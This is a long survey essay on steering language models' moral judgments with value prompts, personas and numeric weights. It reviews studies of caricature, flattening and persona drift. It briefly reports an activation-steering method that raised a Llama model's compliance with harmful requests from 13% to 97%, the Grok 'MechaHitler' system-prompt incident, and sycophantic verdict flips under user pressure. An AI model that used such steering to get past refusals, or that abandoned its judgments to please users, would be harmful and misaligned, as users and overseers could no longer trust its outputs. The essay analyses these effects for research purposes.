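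Yuan and colleagues compared the models with 100 people for two of the seven values. People who leaned towards utilitarian answers scored 0.8 points further right and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who leaned away from them, and naming utilitarianism moved the models in the same direction. People who leaned towards deontology scored 1.5 points more libertarian, whereas naming deontology moved the models 0.9 points towards authoritarian. Yuan and colleagues made no such comparison for care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, the values that moved the models most.

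In another version of the study, the researchers gave each model a set of answers to moral scenarios that favoured or rejected utilitarianism. The models then moved in fairly similar directions, with an agreement score of 0.75 out of 1. When the prompt only named utilitarianism, agreement fell to 0.22. The name alone apparently left open questions that the examples settled, and each model answered them in its own way.

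*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) also found that changing one value affects others, and that these links between values differ from those in human psychology. A user therefore can't rely on her knowledge of people to guess what else a value prompt will change. Role prompts caused broader changes than adjusting a single feature inside the model.

### Prompted values and values from training

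A model can express a value because it was prompted to or because training made it likely to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, examined whether these two processes are the same inside the model. A model's internal state at each step of writing is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average for answers that did not. They did this separately for answers given with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" and answers given without one. Adding either result to the model's internal state made the model express the value more.

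The two overlapped, but the prompted version steered somewhat more strongly. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the unprompted version. In free-form answers scored out of 10, the two were nearly equal, at 1.04 and 0.98. The prompted version also produced less varied wording and tended to repeat keywords, such as "success" for achievement.

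Han and colleagues measured how varied the responses were, not how natural they seemed to readers, although the result is sometimes described as a trade-off between steerability and naturalness. They cite earlier research for the claim that explicit instructions make answers less natural and exaggerate the value. For Ana, the risk is advice that mentions autonomy in every sentence without giving it more weight in the decision.

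They also found that the difference between the two versions was similar for all ten values they studied, which suggested that it might represent following instructions in general. To test this, they strengthened this difference in a Llama model given harmful requests and system prompts urging it to comply. The success rate rose from 13% to 97% on one set of requests. So a value prompt seems both to activate ideas related to the value and to make the model more inclined to follow the prompt.

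Badly written instructions can cause a deployed system to fail. On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's statement, which blamed an update that had mistakenly added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The Decoder reported that the instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and that Grok had mirrored the tone of the posts it was answering.

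PolitiFact also reports that xAI had updated Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The offensive posts came after this update, but that doesn't show the update caused them. If xAI's account is correct, instructions made an otherwise unchanged model behave in a way the company says it never intended. Those instructions concerned tone and attitude, not a named moral value, so the episode is only loosely comparable to telling a model to "prioritize autonomy".

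### The case for using words

Value prompts have advantages over weights. A user doesn't need to know which considerations a case involves or set a number for each. If Ana's father drives a school bus, a prompted model can consider the children's safety even if she never mentioned it. A scoring system with a fixed list of considerations might miss it, although one that generates its own list, like Kaleido, could include it.

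A prompted model can also work out what a value requires in a particular case. Respecting autonomy might mean keeping quiet if Ana's father understands the risk, but telling him more about it if he doesn't. Recent models did well in CLASH when one value came first, without a list of considerations or a score for each. This suggests that they can often apply a priority to a long, complicated story.

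But models don't respond to context quite as people do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed one detail at a time in dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Almost all 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

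Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, it had the smallest effect, at 8 points, while a close relationship had the largest, at 12. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. The study used no value prompts, but it suggests that a model left to decide what autonomy means between a father and daughter may give their relationship less importance than Ana would.

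Ana can reduce this risk by writing a fuller instruction that specifies what autonomy should outweigh and where it should give way, such as "respect his decision unless the drinking could kill him, and don't lie to the doctor if she asks". A single set of weights can't express exceptions like these without extra rules. Ana has now made the moral choice herself, though the model still has to judge whether the drinking could kill him.

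## Comparisons of prompted personas with real people

A persona prompt such as "answer as a conservative" requires the model to infer what the group's members value, so researchers compare its answers with those of real members. In most of these comparisons, the simulated group was more extreme than the real one, more uniform, or both.

### Caricature and flattening

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature of a group as simulated answers that are distinguishable from other people's answers and also exaggerate the group's distinctive traits. Being distinguishable isn't a fault, because groups do differ on some questions. Answers that are completely wrong about a group aren't a caricature, because a caricature keeps some likeness to its subject.

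They tested GPT-4 on 15 personas, each defined by a single label such as "conservative" or "Hispanic", in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes comments on a topic as the persona, then on the same topic as just "a person". It also writes comments as the persona with no topic given.
2. A program tries to tell the persona's comments on the topic from those of the unspecified person. If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature.
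3. Otherwise, the persona's comments get an exaggeration score. A score of 0 means they resemble the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and 1 means they resemble what the persona writes when there is no topic at all.

On the topic of computers and electronics, the model wrote about computers when prompted as "a person" but mostly about identity when prompted as "a nonbinary person". The program could distinguish every persona from the unspecified person. "Conservative" was among the five most exaggerated personas in both forum comments and survey answers. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so a detailed question like Ana's may produce less.

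A high score in this test means that the text reflected the persona's identity more than the topic. It does not show that the persona was more extreme than real conservatives, because all the texts came from GPT-4.

Flattening is the loss of differences among people, either within a group or between groups. One set of answers can contain both flattening and caricature. Suppose five libertarians and five other people rate how wrong it would be for Ana to tell the doctor, from 1 to 7, and a model then simulates all ten:

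| | Libertarians | Others | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| Simulated answers | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 |

The gap between the groups has doubled, which is caricature, and the disagreement within each group has vanished, which is flattening.

Recent models make both errors. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to US surveys. The models then answered the questions those respondents had answered. The table shows results for a survey with 14 questions on subjects such as climate policy and taxes. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

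| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Spread of answers within a party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Two separate samples of real people differed by less than 10% on the first two measures. The two open models showed the same pattern on two other surveys. GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme, but it answered all the questions in one reply, while the others answered them one at a time. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its answers more consistent. The questions were also about political opinions, where party matters more than it would for most moral dilemmas.

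### Political personas on moral questions

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 such scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model, using 14 personas in opposed pairs. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far less capable than current ones.

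For each persona, they measured nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old. Each is a difference in the probability of being spared, from −1 to +1. The distance between two opposed personas combines the nine differences:

distance = √ Σ (first persona's preference − second persona's preference)²

GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. Spread evenly, that would be a difference of 0.16, or 16 percentage points, on each preference. But the personas differed especially on social status, with the conservative persona tending to save people of higher status and the progressive persona tending to save people of lower status.

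Human conservatives and progressives barely differed. Every human group in the data leaned towards saving people of higher status, and answers differed more by age and gender than by politics. GPT-4o applied a political division to a question on which conservatives and progressives mostly agree.

The political personas also did not bring GPT-4o closer to the groups they named. Without a persona, its preferences were at a distance of 0.85 from those of people in general. With the conservative persona, they were 0.90 from those of human conservatives, and with the progressive persona, they were 1.16 from those of human progressives. The "older" persona did reduce the distance, to 0.71. For GPT-3.5, 13 of the 14 personas brought the model closer to the matching group than its default was to people in general.

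A weakness of the human comparison is that many participants placed themselves near the middle of the scale from conservative to progressive. Someone slightly to one side of centre may hold much milder views than the person implied by "You are a conservative person". That could account for part of the contrast between personas and people, but it doesn't explain why the progressive persona reversed a preference that all the human groups shared.

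In an older experiment, a persona prompt made a model less like the people it was meant to imitate. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, a version of GPT-3 answered a questionnaire that scores five moral foundations from 0 to 5. Without a persona, its five scores differed from those of conservatives in an online sample by a total of 1.23 points. With the prompt "You are politically conservative", the total rose to 2.44, so the prompt's effect was −1.21 on the before-and-after measure that Wu and Bodhwani propose. The model also moved further from American and Korean conservatives in two student samples, though by less.

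The main cause was fairness, which real conservatives rated highly but the prompted model weighted much less. The researchers suggested that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. In a separate task, the same prompt cut the model's average donation to a children's charity from $93 to $24, although research on Americans has found that conservatives give more than liberals.

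GPT-3's default answers were already close to those of conservatives, so a persona prompt could improve the match only slightly and could easily overshoot. The default answers were much further from those of liberals, at a distance of 4.03, which the prompt "You are politically liberal" reduced to 2.53. A persona prompt may therefore do the most harm when the model's default answers already resemble the group's, and users have no easy way of knowing when they do.

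### Measuring the exaggeration

*CoMPosT* measures exaggeration from the text alone. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, used a formula from research on human stereotypes that compares predictions with real answers:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × own group's real average − γ × other group's real average

The prediction is accurate when γ is zero and moves away from the other group's average when γ is positive. Suppose the real averages are 5 and 3, as in the libertarian example, and γ is 0.5. The prediction is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6 for the first group and 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 for the second. When γ is the same for both groups, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so here it doubles from 2 to 4.

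Jeoung and colleagues applied this to ten questions from a long-running US election survey. The average γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. People who made the same predictions averaged 0.44. Taken at face value, people's predictions nearly doubled the gap between the parties, and GPT-4's nearly tripled it.

These averages are unstable because γ is the error divided by the real gap between the groups. If the real averages are 4.2 and 4.0, a prediction of 4.6 for the first group is only 0.4 too high, but its γ is 2. One or two questions on which the parties nearly agree can therefore dominate the average. Each model's γ did vary widely from question to question.

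The survey questions also differ from a persona prompt. Respondents gave their own positions on issues such as public health insurance, while the models predicted the position of "the Democratic Party". A party's programme can be more extreme than its voters' views, so a prediction of 6 might be right about the party even if its voters average 5. The human predictions have the same ambiguity, so comparing models with people is fairer than comparing either with the real averages.

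On a moral values questionnaire that 919 people had answered, five of the six models had a lower γ than on the political questions. Llama 2 70B was almost exact on average, with a γ of 0.02, and Llama 3 8B understated the differences. There were no human predictions for this questionnaire.

A person's guess about the other party's views may be no more accurate than a model's. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 partisans rated their own support for buying environmentally friendly products and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were too low by 1.49 standard deviations, while the answers of a model prompted to be a Republican were too low by 0.61. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were off by only 0.24. If Ana, as an outsider, wrote down what she thinks conservatives value, her description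 could be a worse caricature than the model's.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three corrective prompts: a warning about the tendency to overrate a group's distinctive traits, a request for reasons, and a request to revise the model's first answer, shown with the warning. They evaluated these prompts with a different measure, κ, calculated for the answer that the model associates most distinctively with a group. κ is how lopsided that association is, divided by how common the answer really is in the group. If a model gives an answer 20 times as often for Republicans as for Democrats, and 25% of Republicans actually choose it, κ is 20 / 0.25 = 80.

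On the political questions, the prompts lowered GPT-4's κ from 115 to between 25 and 33. They hardly changed Qwen2.5's, which stayed between 10 and 11, and the warning raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17. The survey respondents' own answers had a κ of 18, so two models were below the human figure before any correction. A lower κ is therefore not always more accurate, and it doesn't show whether the predicted average moved closer to the real one. The prompts made the older GPT models less stereotyped, but they don't reliably make a persona's answers match a group's.

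### What happens when the persona has more detail

The obvious remedy for a crude label is a fuller description. But adding detail can replace exaggeration with flattening.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured the divergence between countries in simulated people's answers as a percentage of the divergence in real people's answers. A score below 100% means the simulation understates the differences between countries, and a score above 100% means it exaggerates them. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four open models, using six questions from the World Values Survey and a 50-item personality test.

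When the prompt named only the respondent's country, divergence between the simulated countries was 184% to 501% of the human level. When it described the respondent's background, personality, beliefs and lifestyle, divergence fell to between 14% and 59%. The detailed personas still did best in most cases on the usual measures of accuracy. Those measures compare each simulated country with the real one, so they can improve even when the simulation loses most of the differences between countries.

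Part of this flattening came from the design. Chae and colleagues drew the detailed traits from a fixed list without regard to country, so an Indian and a German persona could receive the same beliefs. Their percentage also measures only the size of the divergence, so it could stay the same if two countries swapped places.

A high percentage can even arise because a model's answers vary too little within each country. Suppose real answers are spread evenly from 1 to 4 in one country and from 2 to 5 in another, and a model simulates the first with equal numbers of 2s and 3s and the second with equal numbers of 3s and 4s. The averages are still 2.5 and 3.5, so the model has not exaggerated the gap between them. But the two sets of answers now overlap less, which doubles the measure to 200%. Some of what the measure classes as caricature may therefore be a loss of variety within countries.

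Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested much more detailed personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics, occupation and hobbies. They gave 1,144 of them to eight models, mostly open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer for every persona on 17 of the scenarios.

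Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety "persona collapse", but they had no human answers to the moral scenarios for comparison. Politics may also explain little of the variation in people's answers to many everyday questions, as it did in the Moral Machine. The identical answers are less plausible, since 1,144 very different people would seldom all agree. Persona collapse also varied by task. A Llama model trained for role-play chose "3" for 84% of its answers to a personality test, yet it gave the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios.

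The personality test did include a human comparison, in which the models that followed their personas best also exaggerated trait differences most. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each trait. In every model whose scores closely followed these levels, the "high" and "low" personas scored more than six standard deviations apart, and in Qwen3-32B they scored 13.7 apart. Xiao and colleagues compared these gaps with differences between human groups, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

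That contrast is too stark, because groups such as men and women are not selected for having high or low levels of a trait. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top third of people already differ from the bottom third by about four standard deviations. A difference of six is therefore less remarkable than it looks, though 13.7 is still far larger than one would expect in people.

A simulation might get the sizes of differences wrong but still reproduce which groups disagree most. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* with pairs of groups defined by up to four attributes, such as education, income and religion. For each pair, they compared the disagreement between the real groups with that between the simulated ones. A correlation of 1 between the two would mean the model's differences rose and fell exactly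 with the human ones.

Across six Qwen and Llama models, the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.30 on US opinion questions and from −0.30 to 0.09 on the Moral Machine. Even the highest values show only a weak tendency to separate groups more when they disagree more, and the most negative values show a tendency to separate the groups that were closer together. However, the researchers had picked pairs with strong human disagreement, and leaving out the milder pairs narrows the range and usually weakens a correlation. The results are therefore better evidence that models rank strong disagreements badly than that they fail to distinguish strong disagreements from weak ones.

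Longer descriptions did not help. Bhattacharyya and colleagues lengthened each of ten personas by more than 1,000 tokens without adding new attributes, and no persona's agreement score with human moral judgments changed by more than 0.04.

How much an attribute counts seems to depend on the question and on what else is in the prompt. "Conservative" on its own shifted GPT-4o's answers too far on the Moral Machine, but politics had almost no effect as one of 26 attributes on everyday moral scenarios. Bang and colleagues' personas had only six attributes, two of them political, and the questions were also political, so party had the most influence. A user who writes "answer as a conservative nurse from Ohio" cannot set how much each part should count.

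Bang and colleagues tried making a model's word choices more random, telling it that real people hold mixed views, and giving each persona a life story. With Qwen, all three changes made the simulated public look less rigid, but mainly because each persona answered less consistently. When asked the same question twice, the personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real respondents were after ten days.

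Their own method gave each persona lasting differences from other members of its party. The prompt stated how closely the persona followed politics, how important six basic values were to it, and on which issues it disagreed with its party. The researchers split each survey's respondents into two halves, simulated one half, and then adjusted the simulated answers outside the model to match each party's totals in the other half. With Qwen, the simulated people were nearly as consistent as real ones, and the links between their opinions were more realistic than with any other persona type at a similar level of consistency. The gains with GPT-6.1-Sol were partial. The researchers drew the values in these prompts at random, so the method can make a simulated population more varied, but it doesn't identify what a particular person values.

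### Groups that the personas fit badly

A persona prompt can help with some groups and harm others, and an average over all groups can hide this. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models judge how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without a description of the reader. They compared the answers with 43,402 judgments from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education.

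Without a persona, the models' judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated people. A persona describing the reader had little effect on average in models trained to follow instructions. But it moved their judgments towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, whom the models already represented worst without a persona. This shift was largest for judgments of offensiveness. Combining two attributes made it worse, and larger models had the same problem.

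One comment in the data attacked laws about what women may do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, prompted to answer as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. The example shows how a model given a persona can answer almost unanimously for a group whose members disagree. Four people are far too few to represent women's views, and each text had only about six ratings, so the study bases its conclusions on averages over thousands of texts.

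Demographic labels may have hardly any effect on models' moral judgments. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports only weak differences between personas that varied in age, gender and student status. Similarly, Russo and colleagues' demographic personas did not bring models closer to the split of opinion on a forum. Age and gender are poor predictors of how someone would judge Ana's case, so a small effect could be accurate, but it would not help someone who wanted the persona to change the answer.

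### Whether numeric weights avoid the problem

A language model asked which value weights a libertarian would use may exaggerate them, just as it exaggerates a libertarian's answers.

Suppose that libertarians on average give autonomy a weight of 1.1, other people give it 0.9, and both give every other consideration 1. In Ana's case, a weight of 1.1 leaves the total just above zero, so the average libertarian would tell the doctor. Suppose also that a model exaggerates the difference in weights as much as GPT-4 exaggerated party positions, with a γ of 0.89. It would set the weight at 1.89 × 1.1 − 0.89 × 0.9 = 1.28. The verdict flips at 1.125, so the system would wrongly advise against telling. Even the γ of 0.44 found in people would give a weight of 1.19 and the same wrong verdict.

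With numeric weights, Ana can see the 1.28. If a survey puts the real figure at 1.1, she can change the number, and every later verdict will use it. With a persona prompt, she can only ask the model to be less stereotyped, and such requests had very different effects on different models. She could also set the weights to match her own priorities instead of libertarians', as she originally wanted.

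A single set of weights for a group also flattens it completely, because every simulated member reaches the same verdict. Suppose libertarians' weights on autonomy are normally distributed with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 45% of them are then above 1.125 and would not tell the doctor, but the average weight gives "tell" for everyone. A system can avoid this by drawing different weights for each simulated person, but it needs data on how much the group's members differ, as well as on their average.

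Correcting the weights does not change the scores. If the model's scores mainly reflect how White, college-educated people view a case, that view will affect the results for everyone, whatever their weights. Two people can give respect the same weight but disagree about whether a remark was disrespectful, and that disagreement belongs in the valence score. Bang and colleagues found a similar limit when they corrected ordinary personas outside the model. Matching each party's real totals necessarily removed the exaggerated gap between the parties, but the links between opinions on different issues were still unrealistic.

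None of these studies compared personas with weighted moral scores. Weights have the advantage that users can inspect and correct them, but we don't know whether weights guessed by a model would start out less exaggerated than its personas.

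## Tests of whether a persona holds across cues and long conversations

Even if a persona matches a real group in one test, its answers may change when a user signals the same group in another way, or drift as a conversation goes on. Researchers have observed both problems, mostly in practical advice, tone and identity. There is much less evidence on moral judgments.

### Different cues for the same group

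In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law to three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts signalled the user's race or gender through a stated identity, a first name or earlier dialogue. To signal race, the researchers also rewrote requests in African American English.

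For each question, they measured how far a cue shifted the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then correlated these shifts across questions.

The way a prompt signalled race affected the pattern of answers more than which race it signalled. Answers correlated at about 0.66 between different types of cue for the same racial group, compared with about 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same. Names and stated identities agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, while dialect agreed least with the other cues, at 0.49.

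One reason is that the models often missed the less direct cues. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a stated identity, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, and less than 2% of the time from earlier dialogue. The cues also carried other information. Earlier dialogue adds topics and makes the prompt longer, while dialect changes the wording of the request.

A user who wants a conservative persona could write "answer as a conservative" or "answer as a Republican voter", or describe a churchgoing farmer who wants lower taxes. The model may give a different set of judgments for each description, even if the user has the same person in mind. A good result with one description is weak evidence about the others.

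However, the cues in this experiment described the user, not a role for the model to play, and none was political. The researchers also chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender. A model might separate conservatives from progressives more clearly on questions where the two groups disagree.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested role prompts directly, again for race and gender. They compared three formats: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", and a short interview in which the persona states her identity. They also varied whether the prompt indicated the persona's group with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", an ordinary description or labelled categories.

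Names and the interview format reduced stereotyping in the self-descriptions that five open models wrote. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was prompted in English with descriptions in the "Think of" format and wrote about 70% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language. With the interview format, it wrote all of them in English.

The effect on opinions was smaller. For the model closest to real survey answers, the interview format reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated race and gender explicitly. When the prompt used names instead, the distance stayed at 0.14. Random answers had an average distance of 0.25. Two larger models did worse than random, probably because they put almost all their probability on one answer where real groups disagree.

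### Why paraphrasing can matter less

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reworded personas in three ways while keeping every attribute the same, and measured the average distance between each model's internal states for different personas. This distance stayed between 8.3 and 8.5 for a small Qwen model and between 16.3 and 16.8 for a large one. But adding attributes to the personas cut the large model's distance by more than half.

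This is compatible with the results on cues, because a paraphrase keeps the information in a prompt the same, while a different cue changes it. Lutz and colleagues varied both in one experiment. The choice between two phrasings of each prompt had no significant effect on how unevenly the models stereotyped different groups, but names and the interview format reduced that unevenness in all five models.

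The paraphrase test also measured distances between internal states, which can stay the same while answers change. Suppose two personas rate telling Ana's father's doctor at 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), and a new wording moves the ratings to 5 and 7. The ratings are still 2 apart, but the first persona now leans towards calling it right instead of wrong.

Small edits to a dilemma can change a model's moral verdict even without a persona. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), adding a trivial detail to forum dilemmas flipped about 7% of verdicts. Replacing the forum's usual opening, "AITA" (short for "am I the asshole"), with "Am I at fault" flipped 21%. The second edit may be more than a paraphrase, since "AITA" could cue the model to judge as the forum's members do.

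### How researchers measure drift

Asking a model about its persona during a conversation could remind it of the persona and change what it does next. Researchers avoid this by copying the conversation so far, asking a test question in the copy, and discarding the copy. *SPASM* (2026) repeats the same questions before each turn and treats a growing difference in meaning between the answers as drift.

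Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, added a control for length. They asked the same questions after a real coding session and after meaningless filler of equal length, then subtracted one score from the other:

drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session

The score measured, from 0 to 3, how closely an answer matched an AI assistant's usual manner. For example, the typical answer to a question about a model's favourite programming language is that it has no preferences, but after a long session the answer might be Python. In the main test, which used a session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models from 10 organizations had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20 and GPT-6 stayed near zero, so newer models don't all drift less.

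The change usually appeared early and then stayed fairly level. Its size is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about the average direction across a larger set of 57 sessions. Simple counts of features such as hedging phrases also changed, which suggests the shift in style was real. But the shift was in tone, away from the model's default persona, and the test included no moral judgments.

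### Proposed causes

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) discusses two explanations from earlier research for why models drift from their personas. One is that the persona instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. The other is that training rewards agreeable replies, which pulls models away from less agreeable personas.

Ding and colleagues compared each session with filler of the same length, so length alone can't explain their results. Transcripts of unrelated coding sessions changed the models' tone about as much as the original session did. The content of a conversation seems to matter, even when it has nothing to do with the test question.

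In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three open models. They compared each model's internal states when it acted as its usual assistant with its states when it played other characters. They used the difference as a scale for how assistant-like each reply was. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the models' own nature moved them away from it.

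The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Drift may therefore depend heavily on the user's latest message, as well as on the conversation's length. Ana's questions about her father are emotional, so they could move a model away from its usual manner, though Lu and colleagues didn't test whether its moral verdicts would change too.

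A software fault can make a persona disappear. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines Paul, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 that had started referring to Paul as someone else. The software had sent the persona instruction when a session began but not when it resumed. In a reconstruction of this fault that included automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the instruction every time.

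The conversation could sometimes sustain the persona without the instruction. After a rich exchange with a person, the persona survived in all 20 sessions. But agents could also lose the persona and still converse normally, which hid the loss. Of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered, only one still identified as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group. These results are about identity, but users could find a missing value prompt just as hard to notice.

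### Restating the persona

Leins and colleagues tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about a school day. Four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest four messages, giving a total from 0 to 54.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
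| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting to give the reminder until the scores showed drift had no clear overall advantage over giving it on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. For the tailored correction, another model compared the student's current symptoms with those at the start and wrote instructions to restore what was missing.

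The 87% applies only to the period after the second of seven measurements, when reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with tailored corrections and 19.9 points without reminders, so the total loss was about 61% smaller with corrections. The model writing the corrections was also given ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the result, so the method may work less well for traits that are harder to measure.

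Some of the decline may reflect a natural change of subject rather than a failure, since a student who has already described a chaotic lesson might move on to a topic that reveals fewer symptoms. The experiment measured behaviour in conversation, not moral judgment.

In Ding and colleagues' test, a single short reminder restored the assistant's usual tone in nearly all the models. But the reminder stated that they had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly answers a question about a favourite programming language. A model reminded to "prioritize autonomy" would have to work out much more of its answer.

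### Values and verdicts over many turns

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, came closer to testing whether assigned values last. They based 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. The personas then discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age in about 4,000 conversations.

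About half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2% to 7% drifted later. For these personas, checking the first few answers would have caught far more failures than watching for drift. The models received summaries of earlier conversations instead of full transcripts, which may have limited the drift.

A model can drift from its assigned position when another model argues against it. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models argue for and against controversial policies over 20 turns. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral, and some GPT models told to oppose a policy came to support it. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive, but it also leaned that way when it had no assigned side, so its default view may have helped it hold that position.

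Users can have a similar effect on a model that has no assigned position. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked 289 conversations in which a simulated user argued for one side over five turns. In 44% of them, the model's first verdict didn't match the user's side but its last verdict did.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested moral verdicts directly by having pairs of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas for up to four rounds. The pairs agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas. They agreed on another 25% to 39% in later rounds, after at least one model changed its verdict.

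Changing a verdict in response to a good argument can be reasonable. But if Ana's values stay the same and the model changes its verdict because someone keeps pressing it, the steering has failed. None of these experiments gave a model a set of moral values and then tracked its verdicts on moral cases through a long conversation, so we don't know how often this failure happens.

### Stored weights and fresh contexts

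A weight stored outside the model stays the same throughout a conversation, so if Ana sets autonomy to 2, it will still be 2 after a hundred messages. But the scores can change if the model produces them in the same conversation. Ana's case is nearly a tie with equal weights, so twenty messages complaining about interfering relatives could shift a score enough to reverse the verdict.

A program can prevent this by scoring each case in a new conversation that contains none of the earlier messages. But it can also include "prioritize autonomy" or a persona prompt in each new conversation, which protects verbal steering in much the same way. In Leins and colleagues' experiment, the persona was strongest at the first measurement. This suggests that a new conversation would return the model to roughly that point every time, but they tested reminders only within continuing conversations.

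Starting a fresh context won't fix a persona that misses its assigned values from the start, and it doesn't help in choosing how to describe a conservative. A weight of 2 can't be reworded, but the consideration it multiplies can be named in different ways, and scores can vary with wording.

Both methods also need a summary of the case for the new context. If Ana mentioned her father's new medicine forty messages ago, the summary has to include it, but the summary could also carry over her slant. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, replacing a narrator's regret with a claim that the reaction was justified flipped 11% of verdicts. A summary that presents Ana's silence as justified could shift the scores or the prompted answer.

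## Consistency tests of the scores and the adding up

Numeric reweighting keeps its guarantees only if the scores stay the same when nothing relevant has changed and the system actually multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on tasks other than moral judgment. Scores vary a good deal when models give them as direct ratings. Models with reasoning turned on follow a simple combining rule almost perfectly, but when given no rule, they often use their own.

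### Rating texts and comparing them

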